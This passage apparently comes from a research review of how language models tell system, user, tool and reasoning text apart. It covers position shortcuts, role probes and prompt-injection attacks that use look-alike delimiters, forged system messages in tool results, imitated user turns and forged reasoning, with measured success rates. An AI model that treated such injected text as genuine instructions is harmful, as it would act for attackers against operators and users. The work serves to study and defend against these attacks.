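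However, shifting the position IDs may change more than the key instruction's distance from the start of the text. As noted earlier, the jump in the numbering may itself do some harm. A more serious problem is that the key instruction may also have moved away from the role name "system". General sentences inserted into a system message go between its header and the key instruction, so they separate the instruction from both the role name and the begin-of-text token. Wang and colleagues describe the ID shift as moving the key instruction away from the initial tokens, and if those include the header, the shift also increases the distance from both.

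A model that uses the correct cue, the role name, could produce the same result if its attention to that name weakens with distance. Its accuracy on the key instruction would fall as the gap between the system header and its message widened, while the user's text, still right next to its own header, would be unaffected. To separate the two explanations, researchers could instead put the gap between the begin-of-text token and the system header, as in the earlier Tokyo example, so that the header moves with its message. If accuracy still fell, distance from the start would be the cause.

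### Why the model would prefer position to delimiters

Wang and colleagues think that models rely on shortcuts because ordinary chat formats mark roles too weakly. They also use signal strength to explain why the model learned the task-type shortcut before the position shortcut. The training prompts were short, so system and user text had similar position encodings, and differences in task type may have been easier to learn. The model began to rely on position only after the swapped samples had made task type useless.

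This is plausible, but the results can be explained without it. Training on the swapped data didn't penalise a model for using position, because a key instruction never appeared far from the start. Even a model with a strong representation of delimiters might therefore have learned to use position. When the researchers added training samples with general sentences in front of the key instruction, the problem became less severe, which shows that the shortcut depends at least partly on the data.

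Wang and colleagues object that this kind of repair never ends, since each new training set is likely to leave some other shortcut open. They prefer to strengthen the role signal itself through position-enhanced fine-tuning, which a later section covers. The objection is reasonable as engineering, but the experiments are limited as evidence about mechanisms. They show only that the models used position when the training data allowed it, not that the delimiter signal was too weak to learn.

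These were also small models, briefly fine-tuned on one narrow task. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct handled at most 10% of the attacks correctly, so it had little role separation to begin with, and the position shortcut is a property of the fine-tuned versions. Replies alone cannot show whether other models have a similar shortcut in how they represent text.

### Systemness and position in gpt-oss-20b

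Ye and colleagues used role probes to try to explain why system messages lose priority as they get longer, and why swapping instructions between the system and user roles often doesn't change a model's output. Both observations would make sense if models internally represent early text as system text, whatever its delimiters.

One experiment used 200 conversations from two public collections, with all the delimiters removed and the turns shuffled. The standard system message for gpt-oss-20b, with its genuine delimiters, was then inserted at token 100. If the system direction tracks delimiters, Systemness should be low at first and jump at token 100. If the direction tracks position, Systemness should start high and decline regardless of the delimiters.

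Systemness was nearly 100% at the very start of the text, which came from ordinary conversations and had no delimiters, and then fell almost continuously with position. The genuine system message at token 100 scored about 5%, similar to the unmarked text just before it. In a second version with the system message at the start, Systemness again fell quickly with position. Part of that decline is correct, because the text after the system message isn't system text.

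Ye and colleagues conclude that delimiters and position both affect the same direction, and that position has the stronger effect. They say this confirms Wang and colleagues' hypothesis at the level of mechanism. They have good evidence that unmarked early text gets a high system score. The probe was trained on identical passages in every role, so its training did not link early positions to the system role, yet it still scores early text as system text. The 5% score for the genuine system message is much harder to interpret.

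#### Scores that must add up to one

A role score is a share of a fixed total, so Systemness can fall because the evidence for another role has grown. As an invented example, if a five-role probe gives a token a raw score of 2 for system and 0 for each of the other roles, its Systemness is 65% by the formula in the first section. If some feature of the surrounding conversation then raises the raw score for user to 4, Systemness falls to 11%, although the raw score for system is still 2. Something similar could happen at token 100, where the system message comes after a stretch of ordinary conversation.

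The delimiters can also have a real effect even when the percentages are small. Suppose the same words at token 100 would score 0.5% inside a user message. The system delimiter would then have raised the odds of "system" about tenfold, but the change would hardly be visible on a graph that runs from 0% to 100%. Ye and colleagues compare the system message with the unmarked text before it, which has different wording. Placing the same words at token 100 under each role and reporting raw scores would measure the delimiter's effect directly.

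The probe has no category for text without a role, so it must divide the total score among the roles it was trained on. A system score near 100% may therefore mean only that the start of an unmarked text resembles the system examples more than the others. It does not establish that gpt-oss-20b represents an unmarked chat message as coming from the operator.

#### How well the training balanced position

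Ye and colleagues say the training passages have identical positions under every role. In gpt-oss-20b this takes some care, because harmony's opening delimiter has three tokens for a system message and five for a reasoning message, which also needs a channel marker and its label. If they did not correct for this, the passages would be offset by two tokens. That might matter for the first few tokens of a sequence, but it couldn't produce a decline over a hundred tokens, so position was balanced well enough.

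A more important limitation is that the probe was never trained on a system message in the middle of a conversation, because each training sequence has a single passage after a single opening delimiter. Filler text would have moved the delimiter to later positions, but the published recipe adds it for models that nest their reasoning inside the assistant message, which gpt-oss-20b does not do. If the gpt-oss-20b training sequences had no filler, the probe learned only the effect of system delimiters at the start of a text. The model might mark a later system message along another direction, which this probe would miss.

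Researchers could check this by training a new probe on matched passages with delimiters at many positions, including after several turns of conversation. If that probe could identify a system message at token 100, gpt-oss-20b would still be representing the role there, in a form the original probe could not detect. If the new probe also failed, the claim that position overrides delimiters would be much stronger.

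#### An unusual system role

The experiment covers only gpt-oss-20b, and Ye and colleagues leave other models to future work because, they say, training for system prompts varies greatly between models. The choice of model matters because gpt-oss-20b uses the harmony format, which puts the operator's instructions in the developer message. The system message holds a standard text with the model's identity, the date and the reasoning setting. Laddha and colleagues, whose experiments needed an operator's message, therefore used the developer message and left the system message unchanged.

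In normal use, the system message of gpt-oss-20b is a nearly constant text that always comes first. The model would have had little reason to learn what such a message means at token 100. Its system direction may largely represent the standard opening of a prompt. If so, an early position is nearly part of what the direction represents. The probe has no developer role, so the experiment doesn't show whether a developer message also loses its representation when it comes late.

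Gupta and Tembey adapted Systemness probes to Qwen and Gemma, a use they describe as exploratory. They kept the order of the prompt fixed, so they did not measure how the probe's score changes when a system message moves.

### Does Systemness predict which instruction wins?

The ratio of Systemness to Userness is a better predictor than token count of which of two conflicting instructions gpt-oss-20b will follow (an AUROC of 0.74 against 0.59). Ye and colleagues computed the ratio from activations recorded before the model generated anything, using conflicts from earlier work on the instruction hierarchy. The result is good reason to think that the role directions are related to behaviour.

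It offers less support for the claim about position specifically. The system message came first and the user message second in all 160 prompts, so position varied between prompts only with their length, and length predicted the outcome poorly. If Systemness measured only position, we would expect it to predict the outcome about as well as token count did.

The sample is also small. If the outcomes were evenly split, a standard approximation gives a margin of error of about 0.08 for the ratio and 0.09 for token count. The ratio's advantage is probably real, since both figures come from the same prompts, but its size is uncertain. Because the researchers did not intervene on the activations here, a third factor could affect both the role scores and the model's choice.

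### Which instruction current models follow

If closeness to the start gave text the authority of the system role, models should follow an operator's instruction more reliably when it is at the beginning of the prompt than when it comes later. Laddha and colleagues' experiments, which bear on this prediction, used 12 Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 models with 0.6 to 122 billion parameters, as well as gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b.

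In each trial, a model received a task and at least two short, conflicting instructions. One might ask for every field name in a file to be in camelCase and another for snake_case. Each instruction came from one of five sources: an operator's policy, a repository's configuration, a user's message, the result of a tool call or a saved memory note. The first two sources shared the system message (the developer message in gpt-oss). The wording of the instructions stayed fixed, while their order and whether they shared a message varied.

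The table gives the percentage of replies that followed the instruction in question, out of those that followed one of the competing instructions. Each range covers all the models in a family, with thinking on and off where a model allows both.

| Instruction whose wins are counted | Qwen 3 | Qwen 3.5 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two, both in one message | 72–90% | 80–95% | 75–76% |
| First of the same two, in separate messages | 25–48% | 23–63% | 53% |
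| First of two from the user, a tool or memory | 11–31% | 19–40% | 42–49% |
| System or developer message, sent first | 6–17% | 12–42% | 63–76% |
| System or developer message, sent last | 33–69% | Not possible | 88% |

When both instructions were in a single message, every model followed the earlier one most of the time. This held in the system message, where the models followed the second instruction only 11 to 36% of the time. Role cannot explain this, because the two instructions have the same role. The pattern resembles Wang and colleagues' finding that extra sentences do more harm before the key instruction than after it, but here it appears in models that were not fine-tuned for the experiment.

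The pattern changes between messages. In Qwen 3, the later of two messages usually won, which is the opposite of what one would expect if early text had the authority of the system. When the operator's instruction came first, in the system message, it won even less often than early instructions from the user, a tool or memory did against later ones. Moving it to the end raised its share of wins by 20 to 48 percentage points. The Qwen 3.5 template does not allow a late system message.

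In the gpt-oss models, by contrast, order made little difference between instructions from the user, a tool and memory, but a developer message won most of its conflicts even when it came first. When it came last, it won 88% of the time in both models. The same words with the same label, sent last in a user message, won 63% of the time in gpt-oss-20b and 54% in gpt-oss-120b. The position was the same, so the difference of at least 25 points must come from the role that carried the text. A real developer delimiter therefore has a strong effect on gpt-oss-20b late in the prompt, although Ye and colleagues found almost no Systemness for a late system message in the same model.

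These results are compatible because they concern different roles and different kinds of evidence. But they count against reading the Systemness result as a general failure of gpt-oss-20b to detect high-authority text that appears late in the input.

The gpt-oss advantage depends partly on how one counts replies that ask a question instead of acting, which these models often give and the table leaves out. If such replies count as losses, a developer message sent first wins 51% of the time in gpt-oss-120b and 35% in gpt-oss-20b, compared with 30 or 31% in Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. The larger gpt-oss model still does clearly better, but the smaller one no longer stands out. OpenAI trained both models to rank system above developer above user, which may explain the results. Laddha and colleagues caution that the model families also differ in chat format, how the models were served and other respects,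 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

Even one model can switch between cues. In Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the first of two separate messages won 57% of the time with thinking off and 36% with thinking on, though the sampling settings also differed. In Qwen 3, the later instruction's advantage was 17 to 29 points smaller when both instructions came before the task than when the later one came after it. Distance from the start of the text would not explain this effect. The researchers suggest that a line after the task may look like a correction to it.

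Most of these instructions were a single line, so even a late message was not very far from the start. For 50 of the scenarios, Laddha and colleagues also embedded each instruction in realistic text. The operator's instruction sat somewhere in the middle of a prompt of about 200 words. When the operator's message came first, gpt-oss followed its instruction over the competing one 15 to 30 percentage points less often than when the instructions were bare lines. Wang and colleagues' experiments would predict roughly this, since the operator's instruction now had other text in front of it. But the competing instruction was now embedded in realistic text too, and in the Qwen models the rate rose in some cases and fell in others.

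Laddha and colleagues measured only replies, which cannot show how a model represents these instructions. To find out, researchers could add a developer role to the gpt-oss-20b probe and run the probe on the same instructions in each of these positions. If a late developer message had a high developer score, the direction would match the model's behaviour. A low score would mean either that the model ranks instructions using information the probe doesn't capture, or that the probe had learned to recognise developer messages only near the start.

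## Real delimiters and text that only looks like them

Delimiters are meant to mark roles, while distance from the start of a prompt only happens to correlate with them. But a model can also treat ordinary text that resembles a delimiter as a real one. If a role direction responds to this text too, it can't simply represent the delimiter that the template inserted.

### The correct rule and its close relatives

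The correct rule is to read the role name after the most recent special token that opens a message. Edelman and colleagues prove that two layers with one attention head each are enough to follow this rule, and their construction shows that it differs only slightly from a faulty one.

In the first layer, each token attends to the token just before it and records whether that was a real opening marker, a look-alike or neither. In the second layer, the token that needs to know the role gives every earlier token *j* a score and attends mostly to the one with the highest:

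score(*j*) = *κj* + *β*(*n<sub>j</sub>* + *s<sub>j</sub>* + *ηf<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *n<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if token *j* is the word "user" or "tool", *s<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if a real opening marker comes right before it, and *f<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if a look-alike does. Each is 0 otherwise. The term *κj* favours later tokens, but *β* is so large that a later position can never make up for a missing marker. The number *η*, between 0 and 1, sets how much a look-alike counts.

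In the conversation about Tokyo's weather from the first section, with *κ* = 10 and *β* = 600, the word "user" at position 10 scores 100 + 1,200 = 1,300 when the assistant replies. The word "tool" at position 17 scores higher, at 170 + 1,200 = 1,370, so the model correctly treats the last message as tool output.

Suppose the tool had returned a look-alike marker at position 19 and the word "user" at position 20. The construction treats a look-alike as one token, although real tokenizers split it into several. With *η* = 0, this "user" scores 200 + 600 = 800 and changes nothing. With *η* = 1, it scores 1,400, and the model attributes the message to the user.

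A model with *η* = 1 follows a slightly different rule and reads the latest role name after anything that looks like an opening marker. In conversations without look-alikes, *f<sub>j</sub>* is always 0, so every value of *η* gives exactly the same scores and activations. Training on such conversations therefore does not favor the correct rule over this one.

With other settings, the same two layers determine the role from wording instead of role names. Each token contributes the log of the ratio of its frequency in user text to its frequency in tool text, and the sign of the average decides the role. The table shows which role decisions each rule gets right. The entries for wording assume that the message is long and distinctive enough for the average to be reliable.

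| Rule | Ordinary conversation | Misleading wording only | Look-alike delimiter only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go by wording | Correct | Wrong | Correct | Wrong |
| Read the role name after any marker, real or look-alike | Correct | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Read the role name after a real marker | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Text that imitates both the format and the wording of another role misleads a model that uses either faulty rule. Edelman and colleagues do not prove that training produces any of these settings, and a real model could mix them.

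### What the special token itself adds

The correct rule works only if the tokenizer keeps special tokens out of message text, and software does not always do this. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, point out that vLLM, a common program for serving models, converts the characters of a marker inside a tool result into the real special token. An optional tokenizer setting splits them into plain tokens instead. The researchers used this setting to compare a real marker with its look-alike without changing any characters in the prompt.

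In each test case, a tool result contained a false system message with an instruction to call a particular tool. An attack succeeded if the model called that tool next. One version had real special tokens around the false message, and another had the same markers written as plain text. Plain-text markers take up more tokens, so the researchers split some ordinary words in the version with real markers until both versions had the same number of tokens. Another version replaced the markers with role labels in plain words.

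The table gives the success rate over 400 cases in which the false message asked for a harmful action.

| Model | Real special tokens | Look-alikes | Plain role labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83% | 75% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% | 40% | 52% |
| GLM-4.5 | 71% | 11% | 0% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 85% | 26% | 31% |

Across these cases and another 400 that involved stealing data, the real tokens added 39 to 66 percentage points in Llama, GLM and Seed-OSS. This is good evidence that models have a signal for genuine delimiters. In Llama and Seed-OSS, look-alikes did worse than plain labels.

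Qwen3-8B is the exception, with a gap of 8 points on harmful actions and almost none on data theft. It seems to infer the false message's role from its text while reasoning. When Zhan and colleagues suppressed the reasoning, success with look-alikes fell from 75% to 36%, and the gap grew from 8 to 50 points.

To locate the signal, they replaced the input vector (the list of numbers that represents a token before the first layer) at each marker position. The attack on Llama still succeeded 96% of the time when they used the vector of a different special token, but only 58% of the time when they used the average of the vectors for the marker's plain-text pieces. The attack therefore does not require the exact marker.

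Zhan and colleagues also compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions by their raw scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. In every pair, the tuned version had the stronger preference for real markers. The researchers suggest that models learn this preference in chat training, where special tokens appear only at genuine message boundaries.

### Comparing imitations with genuine requests

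Edelman and colleagues mention that Zhan's group found look-alikes weaker than real special tokens, but report that even recent proprietary models remain vulnerable to look-alikes. Their main measure compares how often a model carries out a task when the user asks for it with how often it does so when the request comes from a tool result that imitates a conversation with the user. The rate for real user requests is a sensible baseline because a model may refuse some harmful tasks whoever asks.

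The researchers tested each model on over a hundred random pairs of tasks from the office applications in AgentDojo. GPT-5.4 carried out 50% of the attacker's tasks when the request was in a real user message and 48% when it was in an imitation of one, a ratio of 96%. Across six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the ratio ranged from 63% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 104% for Claude Opus 5. The researchers doubt that Opus 5 follows imitations more often than real user messages, since 100% is within the margin of error.

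These ratios assume a permissive threat model in which the attacker can put any text into a tool result and the software does not escape characters such as quotation marks and line breaks, which AgentDojo escapes by default. The tokenizer still splits any special-token strings in the text into ordinary tokens, so the correct rule would be enough to resist every attack.

With AgentDojo's default formatting, the ratio for GPT-5.4 was 87%, but the researchers had no success against Claude Opus 5. After they switched the tool output to another common format and escaped the characters in the attack, the ratios were 83% for GPT-5.4 and 84% for Opus 5. So escaping reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

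The researchers also built a simpler test that drew the user's task and the attacker's task from the same pool, so that the attacker's requests would not stand out. Five of six models followed the imitation more than 95% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it 72.5% of the time.

These results don't contradict Zhan and colleagues, who measured how much success an attack loses when its real special tokens become plain text. An attack could lose much of its success and still work often. The imitations also differ, since Zhan's group used a short, fixed block that imitated a system message, whereas Edelman and colleagues imitated several turns of conversation, with wording to match. That longer imitation could work even if the look-alike delimiters had no effect on the model.

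### Asking models who said what

Edelman and colleagues separated wording from structure with a task they call "Who Said What". They gave a model a conversation, picked a snippet that occurred only once, and asked whether the message containing it was a tool result. They then checked whether the model scored "Yes" or "No" higher.

To make the wording misleading, they put several consecutive messages from real agent conversations inside one message, with no look-alike delimiters between them. A passage in the middle might then read like a user's request although it was part of a tool result. To test structure, they filled the messages with random web text, which gives no clue about the sender, and added look-alike delimiters.

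The models relied on different mixtures of cues. Gemini 3.6 Flash was rarely misled by wording but did badly with look-alike delimiters. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes with misleading wording than with look-alikes. Few of the models seemed to use the correct rule.

The comparison between the two conditions is inexact because the researchers tried a range of look-alike delimiters for each model and reported the most effective, but tested wording with only one method of merging messages. The results also changed with the phrasing of the question. Edelman and colleagues say that models that resist one cue may be less prone to the other than the plots suggest, and that a model may change its strategy with the context.

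### How training can replace one faulty rule with another

Edelman and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial language to study why a model would resist misleading wording but accept a look-alike delimiter. User messages and tool messages used tokens from different distributions, and the model's replies followed one distribution after a user message and another after a tool message. To predict a reply well, the model had to identify which type of message came before it.

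The training imitated the stages that a chat model goes through:

- For 500 steps, 90% of the conversations had no separators at all. The other 10% had role names and markers made of ordinary tokens.
- For the next 200 steps, which stood for instruction tuning, every message had genuine special tokens, and its wording matched its role.
- For the last 400 steps, half of the conversations included a message with the wording of the wrong role. The correct reply still depended on the true role.

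After instruction tuning, the models were nearly perfect on ordinary conversations and resisted delimiter look-alikes, but misleading wording fooled them. They attended almost entirely to the content of nearby messages. After the final stage, they resisted misleading wording but were fooled by look-alikes, because they attended to the latest role name at the start of an apparent message, whether or not the marker before it was real. Text that imitated both wording and structure fooled them before and after this stage.

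The construction with *η* explains how this can happen. The final stage penalises a model for relying on wording, so the model shifts towards relying on structure. But neither of the last two stages contains a look-alike, so nothing penalises relying on one. Markers made of ordinary tokens appeared only in the first stage, where they were accurate.

This assumes that early training contains text in chat format, which seems realistic for current models. charlescye, who co-wrote the role-confusion paper, suggests in a forum comment that models presumably see a lot of chat markers in pretraining data before any chat training. It is unknown how many they see, or whether the markers have the same effect as in the artificial language.

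Edelman and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on the "Who Said What" task. They trained one version against misleading wording and another against look-alikes, and tested both on imitations that neither had seen. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | Original model | Trained against misleading wording | Trained against look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | 100% | 100% | 100% |
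| Misleading wording | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Look-alikes of Qwen's own delimiters | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Other look-alikes | 0% | 36% | 100% |

Resistance to one cue clearly did not bring resistance to the other. But the experiment could not show that training against misleading wording increases reliance on structure, as it did in the small models, because Qwen already got every look-alike question wrong and its accuracy could not fall further. On some look-alikes, its accuracy improved.

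The last column also shows that a model can reject every look-alike without relying only on real delimiters. This model rejected them all, including formats absent from its training, but misleading wording still caused an error every time. A model that relied only on real delimiters would have ignored the wording.

### One command in 212 framings

The evidence so far comes from models' behavior and answers, but Ye and colleagues used their role probe to examine gpt-oss-20b's activations. They kept one malicious command fixed and changed only the text around it, so the command's wording could not explain differences in its Userness.

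They wrote 212 framings:

- 73 stated in plain language where the text came from.
- 42 used message headers from the chat formats of 14 other models.
- 67 were variations on chat formats, with changes to capital letters or spacing, or with parts missing.
- 30 were controls that gave no indication of role.

An agent had to summarise a web page with the framed command hidden in it, so the whole page, including the command, reached the model as tool output. The researchers averaged Userness over the command's tokens alone, leaving out the framing and the rest of the page.

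Framings that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the set but all of the top 5% by Userness. That would be very unlikely by chance, even though the top 5% is only ten or eleven framings. None of the framings contained a real gpt-oss delimiter, and the probe's training data contained no look-alikes or statements about who was speaking. Yet look-alikes and statements of this kind moved the command along the direction that real user delimiters produce.

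Userness also predicted whether the attack would succeed. In 1,000 trials with pages based on ten Wikipedia articles, the success rate rose nearly steadily from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

The researchers then used a logistic regression to check whether Userness mattered beyond the role that the framing declared. Userness, measured from 0 to 1, had a coefficient of 6.01 with a standard error of 1.30. When the declared role stays the same, an increase of ten percentage points in Userness therefore goes with about 1.8 times the odds of success. For a framing that declares the user role, the coefficients imply a success rate of about 47% when Userness is 20%, and about 84% when it is 50%.

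Ye and colleagues conclude that role confusion makes the attacks succeed. Their argument does not require that the model itself use the probe's direction. In the forum comments, charlescye describes such directions as "downstream measurements of the internal role feature", and says that early attempts to steer models along them looked promising but proved not to be robust. He compares the study to instrumental variables in economics. The researchers cannot set the model's perception of role directly, but they can shift it by changing the framing and then check whether obedience changes too.

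According to charlescye, a confounding factor would have to vary with the true role delimiters when the content is held fixed, respond to false claims about the user, and affect obedience. He argues that anything with all these properties is either role or a part of role.

This is a reasonable argument, but an instrumental variable is valid only if it affects the outcome through the suspected cause and in no other way. A framing could also make a command more noticeable in the text of a web page, or make it look more like an example than a request.

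The regression gives some reason to suspect such effects. Its coefficients imply that, at the same Userness, framings that declare the user have about 4.4 times the odds of success of framings that declare a tool. Userness may be an imperfect measure of how the model perceives role, in which case the declared role would pick up what Userness missed. But the framing may also affect obedience for reasons unrelated to role. The data aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

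### The same pattern with the prompt format held constant

The earlier comparison by Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, provides a partial check in other models. In both Qwen and Gemma, with the same template for every prompt, the Systemness of the untrusted text separated successful attacks from harmless prompts better than it separated failed attacks from them.

Systemness seems to measure something closer to a text's influence than its visibility as an attack. Gupta and Tembey also trained a probe to detect whether a prompt contains an injection, and on the same prompts it showed the opposite pattern, detecting successful attacks less well than failed ones. Its AUROC was 0.637 for successful attacks and 0.898 for failed ones in Qwen, and 0.821 and 0.980 in Gemma. This is evidence against the explanation that successful attacks are simply easier to tell apart from harmless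 text.

But this evidence is weaker than that from Ye and colleagues' fixed command, because the wording of the attacks varied. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of the failed attacks by adding a sentence that presented the injected instruction as authoritative. Such a sentence could raise both Systemness and obedience without one causing the other. This matters most for Gemma, which had more of the strengthened attacks and where the AUROCs for successful and failed attacks differed by only about 0.05.

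### Role probes trained on random tokens

Edelman and colleagues also trained role probes for Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B to distinguish tool output from user and assistant text. The training conversations had real delimiters, but the messages were made of random tokens, so their content could not reveal the role. The number, order and length of the messages varied, which weakened the link between role and position. A small link remained because the first few messages could never include a tool output.

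The researchers used the probes to detect imitations. The software always tracks which text came from a tool, so it can raise an alarm when the probe assigns any token of a tool result to another role. In 1,000 conversations of each type, the probes flagged every tool result with imitations and none of the clean ones. In a larger test with several kinds of imitation, they detected over 99% with no false alarms. That test had about 2,150 clean examples, so a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would be hard to rule out.

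Asking the model who sent the text also caught 100% of imitations in both models, until the researchers added a line to the tool result telling the model how to answer such questions. Detection by asking then fell to 0% in Gemma and 25% in Qwen. The probes still caught every case, so they evidently read something that does not always show in the model's answers.

For comparison, Edelman and colleagues trained more than a hundred probes per model on identical web text in single messages, a method close to that of Ye and colleagues. Even the best of these did worse than the probes trained on whole conversations. Edelman and colleagues credit the use of whole conversations, but those probes also read every layer at once and trained on 86,650 documents instead of 250, so it isn't clear which change helped most. Training on whole conversations would still address a weakness of the earlier experiment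 on late system messages, whose probe may have seen system delimiters only at the start of a text.

The probes' success at detection also limits what their direction can represent. An imitation inside a tool result scores as user or assistant text. If the direction represented source authority, the imitation would score as tool output because it came from a tool. It would also score as tool output if the direction represented the latest genuine delimiter. Edelman and colleagues plot one example in which the probe responded to the user and assistant parts of an imitation but not to the parts that posed as tool output. They show it alongside a control in which real special tokens replaced the look-alikes.

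Edelman and colleagues therefore describe the probe as reading the model's "belief" about role. On this view, a role direction represents the role the model infers from the available cues, including text that anyone can write. Genuine delimiters push the activation in the same direction as that text does, so a probe can learn the direction from genuine delimiters alone.

The test included only imitations that the model had obeyed at least once in eight attempts, so we don't know how the probe would score imitations that the model never obeyed. If it gave them equally high scores, it might be measuring how much a text resembles another role, rather than the role that determines the model's behavior. Ye and colleagues found that the command rarely succeeded when its Userness was low, which suggests that the score does track obedience, but they used a different probe and model. Scoring the excluded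 imitations would test this directly.

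## When writing style and delimiters disagree

Look-alike delimiters imitate the format that marks a role, but text can also move a model's activations along a role direction just by being written the way a user or a model usually writes. Ye and colleagues conclude that style has a stronger effect than genuine delimiters, and that models encode the two as the same signal. Their data support the first conclusion for the models they tested, but the second remains open.

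### One conversation under three sets of delimiters

The gardening conversation used earlier to check the probes has two questions about growing tomatoes, each followed by gpt-oss-20b's own reasoning and reply. Ye and colleagues ran the same wording through the model with the correct delimiters, with no delimiters, and with everything inside a single user message. They scored each token at the middle layer and averaged the scores by the token's original role.

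| Original role of the text | Score | Correct delimiters | No delimiters | All in one user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

In the last column, Userness was 2% for the reasoning and 1% for the assistant's replies. If the scores depended only on delimiters, the reasoning should have scored as user text there.

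The version without delimiters shows that the direction responds to wording, but wording was the only evidence of role left, so inferring the role from it would be reasonable. The version in one user message is a stronger test because the wording contradicts a genuine delimiter. Much of the text was far from that delimiter, but the probe's training passages ran to 1,024 tokens, so distance alone probably doesn't explain the result.

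This was one conversation in a model that suits the experiment well. In *A Theory of Prompt Injection (and why you should study roles)*, a longer write-up of the same work, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that every model they tested clearly separated user text from assistant text, but fewer separated reasoning. gpt-oss-20b separated all the roles especially well. They also describe the reasoning of OpenAI's models at the time as terse and very distinctive, which would make it unusually easy to recognise from its wording.

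### User text inside tool messages

To test whether the result held more widely, Ye and colleagues took the user turns from 200 real conversations and had each of four models write its own replies. They then put each whole conversation inside a tool message. The table gives the average scores of the user's text at the middle layer.

| Model | Userness, user delimiters | Userness, tool delimiters | Toolness, user delimiters | Toolness, tool delimiters |
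|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 4.1% | 19.5% |

This text kept 76 to 88% Userness inside a tool message, where a probe that followed the delimiters would have given it almost none. The models' own replies similarly kept 85 to 98% Assistantness inside a tool message.

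The tool delimiters still raised Toolness in every model. In three of them, the ratio of average Toolness to average Userness grew by a factor of about three to five. In gpt-oss-20b it grew by a factor of more than 200, because Toolness started below 0.05%. These are ratios of averages, so a minority of tokens could account for much of the change. Even so, the results suggest that the delimiter moves the activations toward the tool role, but not far enough to outweigh the wording.

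Ye and colleagues use "style" in this experiment for both the meaning and the syntax of the text, as determined by who originally wrote it. A request for help looks like a user's message in almost any tone, and a long answer that follows a question looks like an assistant's. The experiment therefore compares delimiters with everything the words reveal about the speaker, not just their manner of writing.

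Results from the middle layer could be misleading if the models identified roles from wording at first and from delimiters in later layers. Ye and colleagues therefore used a separate probe at each layer. In all four models, from the early layers onward, the text in tool messages scored close to how it did under the correct delimiters, and the delimiters never overrode the wording in later layers.

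Scores for the version with no delimiters often fell between the other two, as expected if wording contributed most of the score, the correct delimiter added a little, and the wrong one subtracted a little. Ye and colleagues call the delimiters "weak offsets", which fits the table better than their statement that the delimiter's influence vanishes as the model processes the text.

### Which features of the wording matter

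A finer test separated style from meaning. It used texts from an attack that puts imitations of a model's reasoning in user messages, where the model may trust them as its own reasoning. Another language model rewrote the imitations, changing one feature of the style at a time but keeping the argument. The table gives the average CoTness in gpt-oss-20b. The text was always in a user message, so a probe that followed delimiters would have scored every version near zero.

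| Change to the text | CoTness |
|---|---|
| None | 79% |
| Replace the phrase "The user" | 65% |
| Replace the five most characteristic two-word phrases | 60% |
| Replace "we" and "us" with the third person | 75% |
| Turn clipped fragments into standard sentences | 42% |
| Rewrite the style completely | 20% |

Sentence structure mattered most, but replacing a single phrase lowered the score by 14 percentage points. Another model also rewrote the text for the pronoun change, which lowered the score by only 4 points, so rewriting alone probably has little effect. This control is only partial, because the pronoun change may have altered fewer words than the syntax change.

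Across all 313 imitations, complete rewriting lowered average CoTness from 79% to 29% and raised Userness from 3% to 63%. The user delimiter may have more influence once the wording no longer resembles reasoning. The rewritten text may also read more like something a user would write. The probe's training data give some support to the first explanation, because documents with no obvious role still had activations that revealed their delimiters. If that explanation is right, style overrides delimiters mainly in text with a strongly marked style, which most text in web pages and files lacks.

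Within each imitation, CoTness began low and rose quickly. A model that inferred role from wording would produce this pattern, because each new token would add evidence. But the user's genuine question came just before the imitation and may also have lowered the early scores.

### A missing space as a cue

One cue that Ye and colleagues found is invisible to readers. Tokenizers commonly include the space before a word in the word's token, so "The" in the middle of a line and "The" at the start of a text are different tokens, and the model starts with a different vector for each.

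In harmony, the format of the gpt-oss models, a message's text follows a marker with no space between them, so the first word is tokenized without a leading space. The model's reasoning often starts with "The user", as both reasoning passages in the gardening conversation do, so "The" without a leading space is a common first token of reasoning. Ye and colleagues report that this token strongly raises CoTness by itself, whereas "The" with a leading space does not. They don't give the size of the effect.

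The template creates this cue by joining the marker to the text without a space. If harmony had put a space there, reasoning would have started with the other token, and the model would presumably have learned to associate that one with reasoning. The missing space alone can't identify the role, because harmony joins every message to its marker the same way. The model seems to have learned the combination of a missing space and a word that typically opens its reasoning.

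The cue comes from the template, but it is not a delimiter, because a user's message can start with the same token, "The", and still come from the user. The cue is therefore a shortcut. The probe probably did not learn it from its own training data, where the same passages appeared in every role.

The cue also complicates experiments that move text around. The same sentence can have a different first token at the start of a message than in the middle of one. Researchers need to compare the tokens before claiming that two texts are identical.

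### One feature or two that overlap

Ye and colleagues infer from these results that the model does not represent "tagged as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" separately. In their write-up, they say that the model has "a single feature" for its own reasoning, which both the delimiters and the style activate. In a footnote in the paper, they more cautiously describe the two as the "same up to overlapping linear projections".

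The footnote could also mean that delimiters and style shift activations in two different directions. A probe's score measures only the part of an activation that lies along the probe's direction, so a probe trained on delimiters would respond to style as long as the two directions were not perpendicular. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) makes a similar point about the offset that marks a model's own messages, which a readout will miss if it is not aligned with that offset.

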